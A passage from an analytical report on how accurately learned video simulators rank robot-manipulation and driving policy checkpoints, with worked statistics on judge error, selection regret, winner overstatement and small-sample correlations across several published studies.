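| Zhang and colleagues | Five | Two AI models, with experts settling disagreements | RoboTwin | Video model and policy's reaction |

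*DreamTrue* separates the video model's errors from other errors most clearly, because people judged the videos and the policies never saw them. Its 26 false successes are mostly the video model's errors. In *WorldFailBench*, the two AI judges agreed on 90% of videos, and in a spot check, the verdicts they agreed on matched human judgement 97% of the time. Judge error is therefore unlikely to explain the near-zero correlations.

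Quevedo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on original videos. It recognised 95% of successes in LIBERO and 81% in recordings of a real robot, and it rarely marked a failure as a success. Missing 5% of successes would lower a true rate of 91% by less than 5 points, but the measured gap on the Spatial tasks was 22 points. Rare false successes also could not by themselves raise a policy's score from 9% to 50%. Most of the error in both directions therefore probably came from the video model or from the policy's reaction to its frames. This assumes that GPT-4o is as accurate on generated frames as on original ones, which it may not be, because objects in generated frames sometimes vanish or change into other objects.

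The sampling-steps study has the same gap. It used the same judge in every comparison, but a judge may be more lenient, or stricter, with the blurrier frames that two sampling steps can produce. The check on real episodes also leaves the judge's leniency uncertain. The judge passed six of 24 failures, which is compatible with a long-run pass rate for failures of 12% to 45% (own arithmetic).

Errors of the video model and the judge can add up. Suppose Ctrl-World's rates in the *DreamTrue* test applied to every policy, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged the videos as it judged real episodes. A failed attempt would then count as a success 39% of the time, because some failures don't show in the generated video and the judge passes a quarter of those that do. Policies with true success rates of 20% and 80% would score 49% and 80%, shrinking the gap between them from 60 points to 31 (own arithmetic).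 The stronger policy's score would be right only because its false successes and false failures cancel out.

Developers can measure both parts with little effort by having people judge a sample of the generated videos and having the automated judge score a sample of real ones. If people and the automated judge disagree on the generated videos, a better automated judge may fix the ranking without changes to the simulator. If they agree and the score is still wrong, the error comes from the video or from how the policy reacts to it.

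### Who gains when a developer keeps the top score

A uniform shift leaves the winner unchanged, but an error that favours or penalises a few checkpoints can replace it with a worse one.

Suppose five of the fifty checkpoints in the invented sweep differ from the rest, which still average 60%. The five are weak in the first two rows of the table, with an average true success rate of 50%, and strong in the last two, with an average of 70%. The other errors are the same as in the original sweep, and all figures are averages (own arithmetic).

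| The five unusual checkpoints | Simulator's extra error for them | Winner's score | Winner's true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (50%) | None | 80.4% | 66.0% |
| Weak (50%) | Overrated by 20 points | 83.5% | 60.2% |
| Strong (70%) | None | 83.5% | 70.6% |
| Strong (70%) | Underrated by 10 points | 80.7% | 67.1% |

If the simulator overrates the weak checkpoints by 20 points, about half as much as the first version of WorldGym overrated OpenVLA with low noise, one of those five checkpoints wins 52% of the time. The sweep then has little benefit, because the winner is barely better than a checkpoint picked at random, which would average 59%. But the winner's score is higher than before and overstates its real performance by 23 points instead of 14, so even a short real trial of the winner would probably reveal the problem.

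Underrating strong checkpoints is harder to notice. The developer loses 3.5 points of true performance, but the overstatement hardly changes, at 13.6 points instead of 13.0. In a real trial, the winner would fall short of its simulated score by about the usual amount, which wouldn't reveal that better checkpoints were ranked below it. Finding them requires real trials of some lower-ranked candidates.

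A simulator can also shrink the differences between the best checkpoints without favouring any of them. If it shrinks a true gap of 5 points between two good checkpoints to 1 point, it still ranks them correctly given enough rollouts, but telling them apart takes about 25 times as many (own arithmetic). Any other policy-specific error larger than 1 point can then reverse their order.

None of these studies tested a sweep of checkpoints from one training run, so it is uncertain which of these patterns such a sweep would show. Early checkpoints may move more erratically than late ones, which would make them weaker and less like the good demonstrations the simulator was trained on. If the pattern from the first version of WorldGym holds, the simulator would overrate them. A developer could test this by including one early checkpoint in the real trials, even if it ranks low, and comparing its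 gap between simulated and real success with the winner's.

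## 1X's checkpoint sweeps for humanoid robots

1X, which builds humanoid robots for homes, describes its checkpoint sweeps in a 2025 technical report, *1X World Model: Evaluating Bits, not Atoms*. It scores the checkpoints of a training run in a learned simulator and treats the highest scorer as a promising one to deploy. A round of training can produce dozens of checkpoints, and 1X says each would need hundreds to thousands of real-world attempts for a statistically sound result.

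### A simulator with a built-in judge

1X's simulator, 1XWM, takes a few real frames and a sequence of robot actions and generates a four-second clip. The same network, rather than a separate judge, also estimates whether the attempt will succeed, using a second output called the value predictor. 1X trained the value predictor on recorded attempts, giving the last frame a value of +1 for a success or −1 for a failure and earlier frames a discounted share of that value. Because one network produces both the video and the score, a wrong score does not show whether the error came from the video or the value predictor.

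1X tested the simulator on three tasks with two of its robots, NEO and EVE. In Airfryer, NEO pulls out the tray of an air fryer, drops in an object and pushes the tray back. In Arcade, EVE picks up an object and drops it through an opening. In Shelf, EVE moves an object to another compartment and has to set it down upright.

1X defines "alignment" as the accuracy of success or failure predictions on held-out attempts, where guessing would score 50%. Alignment on Airfryer and Arcade rose with more data. On Shelf, it was 63.06% with Shelf data alone and 71.17% after 1X added a much larger set of Arcade recordings.

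### Two training runs and a different real score

1X charts checkpoint sweeps of two policy designs on Arcade, one trained for about 140,000 steps and the other for about 50,000. It concludes that a checkpoint with a significantly higher simulator score is likely to do better in reality, though not necessarily by the same margin. It claims a high correlation but doesn't give a coefficient or the number of simulated rollouts per checkpoint.

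The real trials were double-blind. Operators ran a randomly chosen policy on one robot in one setting, and 1X combined the results afterwards. Each policy worked continuously for ten minutes and received the score

(successes − 3 × resets + 0.3 × attempts) / attempts.

A reset therefore lowers the score by as much as three successes raise it. 1X intended the last term to reward frequent attempts, but after the division it adds 0.3 to every policy's score. A policy that succeeds in half its attempts and needs a reset in every tenth scores 0.50. With half as many resets, it would score 0.65 (own arithmetic). This score is not a success rate, which is what the simulator predicts, so the difference between the two would not give the overstatement.

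*SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) reports more complete figures for seven checkpoints of a table-clearing robot. Human raters, who did not know which videos were real, scored whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the object and placed it. When the policies acted on generated frames, the correlation with real results was 0.984 and the MMRV was 0.022. On a variant with swapped destinations, which the simulator's training data did not include, the correlation fell to 0.870 and the MMRV rose to 0.171. That MMRV means the worst misordering for each combination of checkpoint and criterion averaged about 17 points. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) also reports a strong correlation across several tasks and training checkpoints.

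1X has published little more about its own sweeps. It announced a public contest in ranking policies with a world model, but had not yet released the details. In January 2026, 1X (2026) described a new version of 1XWM that controls NEO directly. The model generates a video of the task, and a second model works out the actions from that video. 1X chose among checkpoints of this world model by comparing those actions with recorded ones, not by using simulated success rates. The post also compared training methods on real robots, using 30 attempts per task, without blinding or checkpoint selection. As of August 2026, 1X's list of research posts includes no later account of checkpoint sweeps.

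### Failures missing from the training data

Recordings of 1X's own policies improved alignment most, and the failures among them were critical. Without failures, the simulator was biased towards success. Objects moved into easier positions, the gripper's reach was wrong, and obstacles interfered too little. Failures that human operators staged by remote control helped little, because they had obvious patterns that real policy failures lack. The 2026 post still calls some generated videos "overly optimistic about task completion", because they show success where the real robot reaches too far or not far enough.

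*MiraBench* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a video model showed a robot lifting a milk carton even though the instruction said the lift would fail. The paper attributes this to training data that contained mostly successes.

1X does not quantify the bias, but Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured it in other models. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by making the gripper release too early, and ran the altered actions to see which failed. A model fine-tuned on the standard data predicted success for 80% of 484 such failures in LIBERO, but for only 69% of the altered attempts that succeeded. After training that included similar altered attempts, the model predicted success for 30% of the failures and 62% of the successes. In three further training runs, the figure for failures was as high as 43%.

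A ranking depends on the difference between these two percentages. Let h be the share of real successes that the simulator counts as successes, and f the share of real failures that it counts as successes. If both are the same for every policy, one with true success rate t has a long-run score of

f + (h − f) · t.

A true gap of 15 points between two policies would appear as −1.6 points in Xu and colleagues' first model and 4.8 points in the retrained one (own arithmetic). Xu and colleagues did not test whether the retraining improves the ranking of policies.

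Their results also complicate 1X's advice on data. With equal numbers of failures, a model trained on altered demonstrations separated successes from failures much better than one trained on fresh failures by the policy. However, the test also consisted of altered demonstrations, which favours the model trained on them. 1X needs to recognise failures that its policies produce unaided, and training on recordings of such failures may still be the best way to do that.

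In tests with a physical arm, Xu and colleagues compared each predicted final image with real images of a success and a failure. Before the retraining, 27 of 30 predictions for failing actions looked more like the success, and afterwards 10 did. This measure somewhat exaggerates the bias. For one set of 15 failing actions, 13 predictions by an earlier version of the model counted as successes under this measure, but human raters judged only eight to be successes.

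### Same alignment, different overstatement

On a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures, alignment A is the average of h and 1 − f, so h − f = 2A − 1. With 70% alignment, the simulator shrinks every gap to 40% of its true size, whether or not it is biased towards predicting success, but the overstatement depends heavily on that bias.

The table shows results for two simulators with 70% alignment on the hypothetical sweep of fifty checkpoints, assuming 100 rollouts each and no other policy-specific error (own arithmetic).

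| Simulator | Successes counted as failures | Failures counted as successes | Winner's score | Winner's true success rate | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even errors | 30% | 30% | 66.1% | 64.2% | 2 points |
| Leans towards success | 10% | 50% | 84.8% | 64.7% | 20 points |

When the simulator's errors are even, it underrates good checkpoints, which almost cancels the boost the winner gets from luck. The winner's score looks trustworthy, but the selection regret is about 7 points, compared with 5.1 in the original sweep. An alignment figure alone is therefore weak evidence of whether the winning score is too high.

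### The claim of 90% for two checkpoints

The 2025 report claims that if two checkpoints truly differ by 15 points, a simulator with 70% alignment identifies the better one 90% of the time. It gives no derivation. The accompanying post by 1X (2025) repeats the claim and adds that identical starting states and a consistent gap across checkpoints justify even more confidence.

The missing quantity is the number of rollouts. A 15-point gap becomes 6 points in the simulator. For scores near 50%, the difference between two scores from n independent rollouts each has a standard deviation of √(0.5/n). The better checkpoint scores higher 90% of the time if 6 points equal 1.28 of these standard deviations, so

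n = 0.5 × (1.28/0.06)² ≈ 230.

With 100 rollouts per checkpoint the probability is 80%, and with 1,000 it is above 99%. In a perfect simulator, about 36 rollouts would reach 90%. Identical starting states reduce the number needed. If the two checkpoints' outcomes correlate at 0.3 because some scenes are harder than others, the requirement drops from 230 rollouts to about 160 (own arithmetic).

The claim is therefore plausible with about 230 rollouts, as long as the simulator's error rates are the same for both checkpoints. Suppose the better checkpoint succeeds 65% of the time and the other 50%, and the simulator mislabels 30% of successes and 30% of failures for each. It then scores them 56% and 50%. If it instead counts 42% of the weaker checkpoint's failures as successes, both score 56%. Above 42%, the weaker checkpoint scores higher, and more rollouts make the wrong ranking more likely.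 The simulator's accuracy on the weaker checkpoint would only fall from 70% to 64%, which would barely change an alignment figure averaged over many policies.

Davies and colleagues observed a similar loss of separation in a simulator they used for comparison. Three policies with success rates of 79%, 82% and 85% in LIBERO scored 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 percentage points lower in that simulator. Their scores there were thus 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7% (own arithmetic), which puts the best policy last. Rollout noise could explain that order, but the scores no longer show which policy is best.

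### From two checkpoints to twenty

Finding the best of many checkpoints in a sweep is harder than ordering a pair. Suppose one checkpoint is 15 points better than nineteen others, which are all equally good, and each gets 230 rollouts. The best checkpoint outscores any given one of the others 90% of the time, but to win the sweep it must outscore all nineteen, including the one whose score benefits most from luck.

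In the simulator, its lead is 6 points and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so it leads by d = 1.81 standard deviations. If its own noise is u standard deviations, a single rival stays below it with probability Φ(u + d), and all nineteen do with probability Φ(u + d)¹⁹. Averaging over u gives

P(best wins) = ∫ φ(u) · Φ(u + d)¹⁹ du ≈ 0.49.

The sweep therefore picks the wrong checkpoint about half the time. The average selection regret is 7.6 points, compared with 1.5 for the pair. Raising the chance of picking the right checkpoint to 90% takes about 760 rollouts per checkpoint, or about 15,000 in total (own arithmetic).

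If error rates differ between checkpoints, even that may not be enough. Suppose the share of failures counted as successes varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. For checkpoints that succeed half the time, this adds an error to the measured success rate that differs between checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The table shows the chance of choosing the best checkpoint, calculated for this report.

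| Rollouts per checkpoint | Error rates | Best of two | Best of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | Equal | 90% | 49% |
| 760 | Equal | 99% | 90% |
| 230 | Different | 83% | 33% |
| 760 | Different | 89% | 46% |
| Unlimited | Different | 92% | 56% |

The assumption of nineteen equal rivals is artificial. In a real run, some checkpoints are probably almost as good as the best, which makes the best harder to identify, but picking the wrong one matters less. Measured results also show that a method can rank checkpoints well and still often miss the best one. The RACE method of Kim and colleagues, which uses no rollouts, ranked twelve checkpoints with an average correlation of 0.83 but put the best one first only 44% of the time.

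Running real trials on several of the top-ranked checkpoints recovers much of the loss, though those trials then have to identify the best one. With 230 rollouts and equal error rates, the best of the twenty checkpoints ranks in the top three 75% of the time and in the top five 85% (own arithmetic).

### Trends over whole training runs

1X trusts trends across many checkpoints more than single scores, and it uses these trends mainly to compare policy designs. In one comparison, it scored checkpoints from two versions of a policy, one that received the robot's joint positions as input and one that did not. It then ran real trials of the most and least promising checkpoints and found that predicted and real scores were related. Trials of the least promising checkpoints can reveal some that were underrated, but telling the top of a ranking from the bottom is easier than choosing among the leaders.

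1X also compared two ways of sampling actions from a policy. The difference was small for any single checkpoint, but the same method did better in all four base designs, and 1X reports that this generally held on the real robot.

This works because it averages over many checkpoints. Suppose one design is truly 5 points better than another throughout training, and a simulator with 70% alignment shrinks that gap to 2 points. With 230 rollouts per checkpoint, comparing a single pair of checkpoints identifies the better design 67% of the time, and averaging over twenty pairs raises this to 97%. With the unequal error rates from the table above, these figures become 62% and 92% (own arithmetic). Averaging helps less if the errors of neighbouring checkpoints are correlated.

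Averaging over checkpoints does not remove an error that affects every checkpoint of one design. If the simulator overrates the weaker design by 2 points at every checkpoint, perhaps because that design moves more like the recorded demonstrations, the two designs have the same average score however many checkpoints 1X includes. The same kind of error could explain the four matching results on action sampling, because the simulator may favour one way of sampling in every design, so the real trials are better evidence on that question.

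A trend can show which design to train further, or roughly when a run stops improving. But a developer using a sweep to pick one checkpoint to ship must still choose among neighbouring checkpoints whose scores differ mostly because of noise.

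## Eight Gemini Robotics checkpoints in a video simulator: what a high correlation proves

1X reported a high correlation between simulated and real results without giving a coefficient. Google DeepMind's robotics team published a larger comparison in December 2025, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The team scored eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy in a learned simulator and on real robots. The whole study includes more than 1,600 real attempts.

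### The Veo simulator

The simulator is based on Veo 2, a Google model that generates video from text. Choromanski and colleagues trained it further on robot recordings to generate frames from a starting image and a series of robot poses. Their robot, ALOHA 2, has two arms and four cameras. The simulator generates all four views together as tiles of one picture, which helps keep them consistent.

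The eight versions attempted five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box. The researchers paired different scenes and instructions to make 80 test cases. Some instructions were reworded, misspelt, translated or made less specific. Each simulated rollout lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. Real robots attempted the same 80 cases.

The study reports that the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately and that simulated and real success rates had a strong linear correlation. If each version made one real attempt per pair, a measured success rate near 60% would have a standard deviation of 5.5 points (own arithmetic), so the real order of two versions with similar success rates would be uncertain too.

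The researchers then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle to the starting images, and rebuilt the edited scenes in the real world. For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, simulated and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. Because these figures cover different conditions for a single policy, they support using the simulator to find out what makes a policy fail, but they don't show whether it can be used to choose between policies.

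Choromanski and colleagues also tested five versions under each kind of change. The simulator's predictions correlated strongly with real results, especially for new backgrounds and added toys. With new objects, none of the five versions succeeded often, which they note made the versions harder to tell apart.

### Why low scores do not clear the winner

The simulated success rates were lower than the real ones. A shift that affects all candidates equally leaves the winner's lead over its rivals unchanged, including the part that comes from error. The lower rates therefore don't show that the winner can only be better than it looks in the simulator.

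Suppose the simulator in the invented sweep of fifty checkpoints scores every checkpoint 20 points too low. The winner then scores 60.7% on average, 5.4 points below its true success rate. If the developer has learned of the shift from earlier trials and adds 20 points back, the winner's score is again 14.6 points too high (own arithmetic).

The shift in the Veo study may also have differed between policies, which would favour those whose scores it lowered least.

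### Correlations from five to eight policies

Several groups published similar tests in 2026. Three of them used RoboArena, a benchmark that compares general-purpose policies on real robots.

*Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models* (Chen, Leavitt and colleagues, 2026) tested eight policies in a simulator made by Runway, which develops video generators. About ten people rated each of 1,450 simulated rollouts for progress towards the goal. The simulator correctly identified the best and worst policies but misordered some of the six in between. *RoboWorld* (2026) also tested eight policies, with GPT-4o as the judge, and found that the correlation rose with the number of trials.

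*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six policies in the simulator HF-WM. Each policy had 90 recorded sessions, and GPT-5 judged the generated videos. The only ranking error counted in the MMRV was a tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success.

Other tests used a physics simulator as the reference. Davies and colleagues ran each of their eight policies from the same 300 starting states in LIBERO and in the learned simulator PrimeSim. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) compared learned-simulator results with RoboTwin results for five checkpoints from one training run, and *BWM* (2026) compared five versions of π0.5 that differed in ability.

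The table includes the lower end of an approximate 95% interval for each correlation (own arithmetic).

| Test | Policies | Reference | Pearson correlation | Lower end of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 8 | Real robots | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| *RoboWorld* | 8 | Real robots | 0.989 | 0.94 |
| Tu and colleagues | 6 | Real robots | 0.983 | 0.85 |
| Davies and colleagues | 8 | LIBERO | 0.99 | 0.94 |
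| *Pelican-Sim 1.0* | 5 | RoboTwin | 0.994 | 0.91 |
| *BWM* | 5 | RoboTwin | 0.978 | 0.70 |

The intervals use Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

which has a standard deviation of about 1/√(K − 3) for K policies. For a correlation of 0.95 from eight policies, z is 1.83 with a standard deviation of 0.45. The 95% interval for z therefore runs from 0.96 to 2.71, which corresponds to correlations from 0.74 to 0.99. The method treats the policies as random draws from a normally distributed population. Developers usually pick them by hand, so the intervals are only a rough guide.

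With five policies, even a high correlation can be weak evidence. In *BWM*, the simulator RoboScape reached 0.863, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.99 (own arithmetic). *BWM* also reports 0.978 for its own simulator and 0.986 for Ctrl-World, but these figures can't establish which is better.

In the HF-WM and Pelican-Sim tests, as in the *DreamTrue* test, the simulator replayed recorded actions, so the results also leave out any error that arises when a policy responds to generated frames. A new checkpoint has no recorded actions to replay unless it has already run on the robot.

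### What WMBench measures

WMBench, the benchmark that Ma and colleagues built for their simulator GigaWorld-1, contains 2,989 recorded episodes from eight groups of tasks. About half come from human operators and half from checkpoints of the GigaBrain policy. The study also uses 324,000 short rollout segments from more than 100 teams in a public contest. People scored the complete rollouts from 0 to 3, giving a 3 to those with a correct outcome and realistic motion.

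Despite this scale, its main results do not compare policies. One set of correlations relates the human scores to automatic measures of video quality across contest entries. Measures of background stability correlated negatively with the human scores, because a simulator can get a good stability score by generating a still picture that ignores the robot's actions. The headline improvement of 14.9% for GigaWorld-1 is in an average of six automatic video measures, not in how well the simulator ranks policies.

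In the test closest to real use, a policy acted on generated frames in four tasks, including putting a banana into a basket and folding paper boxes. Ma and colleagues compared simulated and real success rates for each task and its steps. GigaWorld-1 came closer to the real rates than three contest entries, which often predicted too many successes. This shows that the simulator's success rates can distinguish hard tasks from easy ones. But a simulator can do this for each policy and still rank the policies wrongly, as the earlier test with fewer sampling steps showed.

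### The developers' case

Chen and colleagues argue that rankings matter most when choosing a policy, although they are also working on more accurate absolute scores. A team that cares only about selection regret can accept wrong absolute scores. It can use the ranking to pick the top few policies and run its real trials on those.

The published results support this for policies that differ clearly. PrimeSim ranked all eight policies in the same order as LIBERO, and Pelican-Sim did the same for its five checkpoints after being adapted with 200 rollouts of the test tasks. Simulation also saves a lot of robot time. *RoboWorld* repeated the comparison of eight policies in 100 GPU hours without using a robot. Developers have good reason to use such a simulator to discard failed training runs or compare a new design with a much weaker one.

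The summary figures can still hide sizable mistakes. Chen and colleagues interpret the MMRV of 0.033 for Runway's simulator as a negligible worst-case error for any pair, but MMRV is an average over policies. If only one pair had been in the wrong order, those two policies would have been 13 points apart (own arithmetic). The swapped policies reportedly performed similarly, so several small mistakes are more likely than one large one.

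The size of the ranking mistakes in the Pelican-Sim test can be calculated. After adaptation with only 100 rollouts, the correlation was 0.958. The Spearman correlation was 0.9, which with five checkpoints means that exactly one neighbouring pair was swapped. Both checkpoints in that pair had the same violation, so the MMRV of 0.074 is two fifths of the gap between them. The simulator therefore reversed two checkpoints that were 18.5 points apart in RoboTwin. Without adaptation, the correlation was 0.902, and two separate pairs were swapped, with gaps that add up to 40.5 points (own arithmetic). Such a mistake leads the developer to choose a worse checkpoint only if it involves the best one.

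### The same simulator with a narrower range of policies

A correlation depends on how much the tested policies differ as well as on the simulator's errors. If the errors are unrelated to quality, as in the normal model used for the invented sweep, the correlation between scores and true success rates is

r = t/√(t² + e²),

where t is the standard deviation of the true success rates and e that of the total error. In the sweep, e is 7.7 points. The table shows what happens when a simulator with this error scores eight policies with different spreads (own arithmetic).

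| Standard deviation of true success rates | Correlation | Pairs in the right order | Winner's overstatement | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.93 | 88% | 4.0 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 points | 0.79 | 79% | 6.8 points | 3.0 points |
| 5 points | 0.54 | 68% | 9.3 points | 3.3 points |
| 2 points | 0.25 | 58% | 10.7 points | 2.1 points |

The simulator is equally accurate in every row. In the first row, the differences between policies are large enough to outweigh its errors. In the third, which has the same spread as the sweep, the simulator puts nearly a third of all pairs in the wrong order. Regret falls again in the last row because all the policies are almost equally good.

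A standard deviation of 20 points is realistic for published tests. The success rates of the eight policies in Davies and colleagues' test ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%, about what one would expect from eight random draws with that standard deviation. The five checkpoints in *Pelican-Sim 1.0* must have covered at least 40 points, since the two swapped pairs alone span that much (own arithmetic). They came from one training run, as in a sweep, but were chosen from different stages to represent different levels of success. A developer who has narrowed a run down to its later checkpoints will see a much smaller range of success rates.

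In the normal model, the winner's expected true lead over the average is r times the lead of the truly best candidate, whatever the number of candidates. The truly best of the fifty checkpoints in the sweep leads the average by 11.2 points, so with r = 0.54 the winner's expected true lead is 6.1 points. A developer who used the correlation of 0.93 from a test on varied policies would expect 10.5 points (own arithmetic). The difference may be smaller in practice, because correlated errors within a training run partly cancel.

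Davies and colleagues' comparison simulator shows the effect in real data. Its correlation with LIBERO was 0.91 across all eight policies, but about −0.1 (my calculation) among the three strongest, whose scores appeared earlier. Three policies within 6 points of each other are too few to measure a correlation reliably, but they are the ones a developer would have to choose between. Davies and colleagues conclude that a simulator that underrates good policies is of limited use for selecting checkpoints.

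Ctrl-World's correlation also varies greatly with the test. It was 0.986 in *BWM*, which used five policies of clearly different ability, but only 0.17 in the larger comparison of seven simulators described earlier. The wider spread of policies in *BWM* and the averaging over tasks in the larger comparison could each explain part of the gap.

A low correlation among similar policies does not prove that a simulator is bad, either. If the true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points and each policy gets 80 real attempts, noise in the real results limits the expected correlation to about 0.67, even for a simulator that reproduces every true rate exactly. The same noise would lower the expected correlation for the simulator in the sweep from 0.54 to about 0.37 (own arithmetic).

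The average error in points is easier to carry over to a new set of policies because it does not depend on their spread. HF-WM's predictions differed from the real success rates by 2.4 points on average, and PrimeSim's differed from the LIBERO success rates by 2.8. If these errors are normally distributed and stay the same size on new checkpoints, the simulators would reach correlations of 0.86 and 0.82 on candidates with a spread of 5 points (own arithmetic), far better than in the invented sweep. The assumption is strong, particularly for HF-WM, which only had to replay recorded actions.

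### Testing the top choice itself

None of these tests has more than eight policies, so they offer little direct evidence about the policy ranked first among fifty. A small test can also show a high correlation by chance. If the correlation in a large population of similar checkpoints were 0.54, a random sample of five would show a correlation above 0.9 about 12% of the time, and a random sample of eight about 3% of the time (own arithmetic).

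*Pelican-Sim 1.0* includes an experiment that measures selection directly, though among action sequences instead of policies. For each starting scene, one policy proposed up to ten action sequences. The simulator generated a video of each, a model trained to judge robot videos scored them, and the robot in RoboTwin carried out the sequence with the highest score. The experimenters also ran all the other sequences to find out whether a better choice existed. I calculated the regret column myself.

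| Sequences to choose from | Success of the selected sequence | Success with a perfect choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.2% | 43.2% | 0 |
| 2 | 51.2% | 52.6% | 1.4 points |
| 4 | 58.0% | 60.4% | 2.4 points |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.4% | 3.9 points |
| 10 | 63.8% | 68.1% | 4.3 points |

Regret rose with the number of sequences, but so did the success rate. In every row with more than one sequence to choose from, selection achieved between 83% and 86% of the possible gain (my calculation). This fits the normal model, in which the share depends on the correlation, not the number of candidates. With ten sequences and Ctrl-World as the simulator, the share was only 37%.

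These conditions are favourable for a simulator because one sequence succeeds and another fails, which is the largest possible difference, while two neighbouring checkpoints may differ in only a few attempts out of a hundred. Tu and colleagues found a smaller benefit when HF-WM helped a policy choose among four short continuations at each step of a task. Success over 90 LIBERO tasks rose from 27.8% to 30.0%. They did not measure the success rate with perfect choices, so the small gain could reflect either poor selection or similarity among the four continuations.

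A direct test of a checkpoint sweep would compare the winner with the other checkpoints on a real robot. In the invented sweep, detecting the winner's true lead of 6.1 points with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 1,000 real attempts with the winner and another 1,000 spread over the rest. At the pace of the OpenVLA evaluation, these attempts would take 80 human hours. Detecting that the winner's score is 14.6 points too high takes about 80 attempts with the winner alone (own arithmetic). A team therefore needs far fewer real attempts to find out that it should not trust the winning score than to find out whether the sweep chose a better checkpoint.

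## Driving policies: ranking versions by rare events

Developers of driving policies also rank versions in learned simulators, but the events that matter most to them, such as collisions, are much rarer than a robot's failed grasps. In one such ranking, Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, compared six versions of a driving policy in a learned simulator and in real vehicles (*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, November 2026).

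### Six versions of Xiaomi's policy

At each step, the policy receives simulated camera images and returns a planned path. A controller steers a simple mathematical model of the car along this path to find the car's next position. The simulator then redraws the map and the surrounding objects from that position, and the world model turns the drawing into new camera images. If the policy starts to change lanes, the next images show the road from further to the side. *WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark for driving world models, uses the same kind of loop and ends a run early if the car hits something or leaves the road.

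Xiaomi reports that the six versions ranked in the same order in the simulator as in real vehicles for both hazardous lane changes and late braking, with Pearson correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. Xiaomi doesn't explain why the correlations are negative, but the simulator and road measures probably run in opposite directions. For example, if the simulator result is a score that rises with safer driving and the road result is a count of dangerous events, safer versions would have higher scores and fewer events. If both tests had counted dangerous events, negative correlations would mean that the simulator ranked the versions roughly backwards.

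With only six versions, the usual 95% intervals for the size of these correlations are about 0.24 to 0.99 and 0.09 to 0.98 (own arithmetic). The matching order is stronger evidence if the match was exact, because six versions can be ordered in 720 ways. However, Xiaomi presents the two kinds of event as examples, and other kinds may agree less well.

Xiaomi also doesn't say how many events it counted. Suppose the versions averaged two events each in both tests, and their true averages had a standard deviation of one event. Chance variation in the counts would then limit the expected correlation to about 0.33, even for a perfect simulator. With ten times as much driving, the limit would be 0.83 (own arithmetic). Correlations as high as Xiaomi's therefore suggest that the events were fairly frequent or that the versions differed widely, unless luck raised the correlations. Either way, the result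 doesn't show that the simulator can rank versions by collisions, which are rarer than late braking.

### NVIDIA's comparison of two simulators

In *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026) compared a learned simulator with another simulator rather than with real vehicles. They ran four policies for 20 seconds in each of 501 recorded scenes, once with images from OmniDreams and once with images from NuRec. NuRec reconstructs each scene in three dimensions and renders it from the car's current position. The traffic, physics and starting conditions were the same for both.

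The four policies ranked in the same order in both simulators by total number of collisions and departures from the road. Basant and colleagues call this direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world. They argue that NuRec closely matches the original recordings when the car stays near the recorded path, and they counted incidents only within 4 metres of it.

That restriction makes NuRec a better reference but narrows the test. It excludes incidents that happen after a policy has strayed further from the recording, when a simulator has to invent more of what the cameras see. The four policies were also easy to order. Three were versions of Alpamayo 1.5 with four cameras, two cameras and one camera, and they ranked in that order. The fourth, a policy built from OmniDreams itself, ranked first in both OmniDreams and NuRec, so an advantage in its own simulator cannot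 fully explain its win. NVIDIA claims a matching order only for all incidents combined, not for each type of collision.

### Twenty versions and the lowest count

*ZYT-World* (2026), a paper on another driving simulator, points out that road tests encounter few of the rare events that matter for safety. Simulated tests have the same problem if their scenes are typical of everyday driving. In the invented sweep, the rollout noise of 4.9 points is about 8% of a typical checkpoint's score. For a driving version expected to collide twice in a test set, the standard deviation is 1.4 collisions, or 71% of the expected count (own arithmetic).

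Selection now looks for the lowest count instead of the highest score, and luck lowers the winner's count. If collisions are independent and a version is expected to have m of them, it has none with probability e⁻ᵐ. Among K equally safe versions, the chance that at least one has none is

1 − (1 − e⁻ᵐ)ᴷ.

If twenty equally safe versions are each expected to collide twice, there is a 94.5% chance that at least one will have no collisions and rank first, although it is no safer than the others. On average, 2.7 of the twenty will have no collisions, so there will usually be a tie for first place. The table shows how a larger test set helps (own arithmetic).

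| Expected collisions per version | Chance that at least one of twenty has none | Lowest count on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 12.6% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 4.6 |
| 50 | Practically zero | 37 |

Even with 25 times as many scenes as in the first row, the winner's count is about a quarter too low.

The error looks small when expressed as a success rate. If the test set has 1,000 scenes, each version's true success rate is 99.8%, and the winner scores 100%. The winner's score is only 0.2 percentage points too high, but that difference is its entire collision risk.

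Selection regret appears when one version really is safer. Suppose one of the twenty is expected to collide once and the other nineteen twice, and the developer picks the version with the fewest collisions, breaking ties at random. The developer then picks the safest version only 13% of the time, compared with 5% when choosing at random from all twenty. With ten times as many scenes, the developer picks it 73% of the time (own arithmetic).

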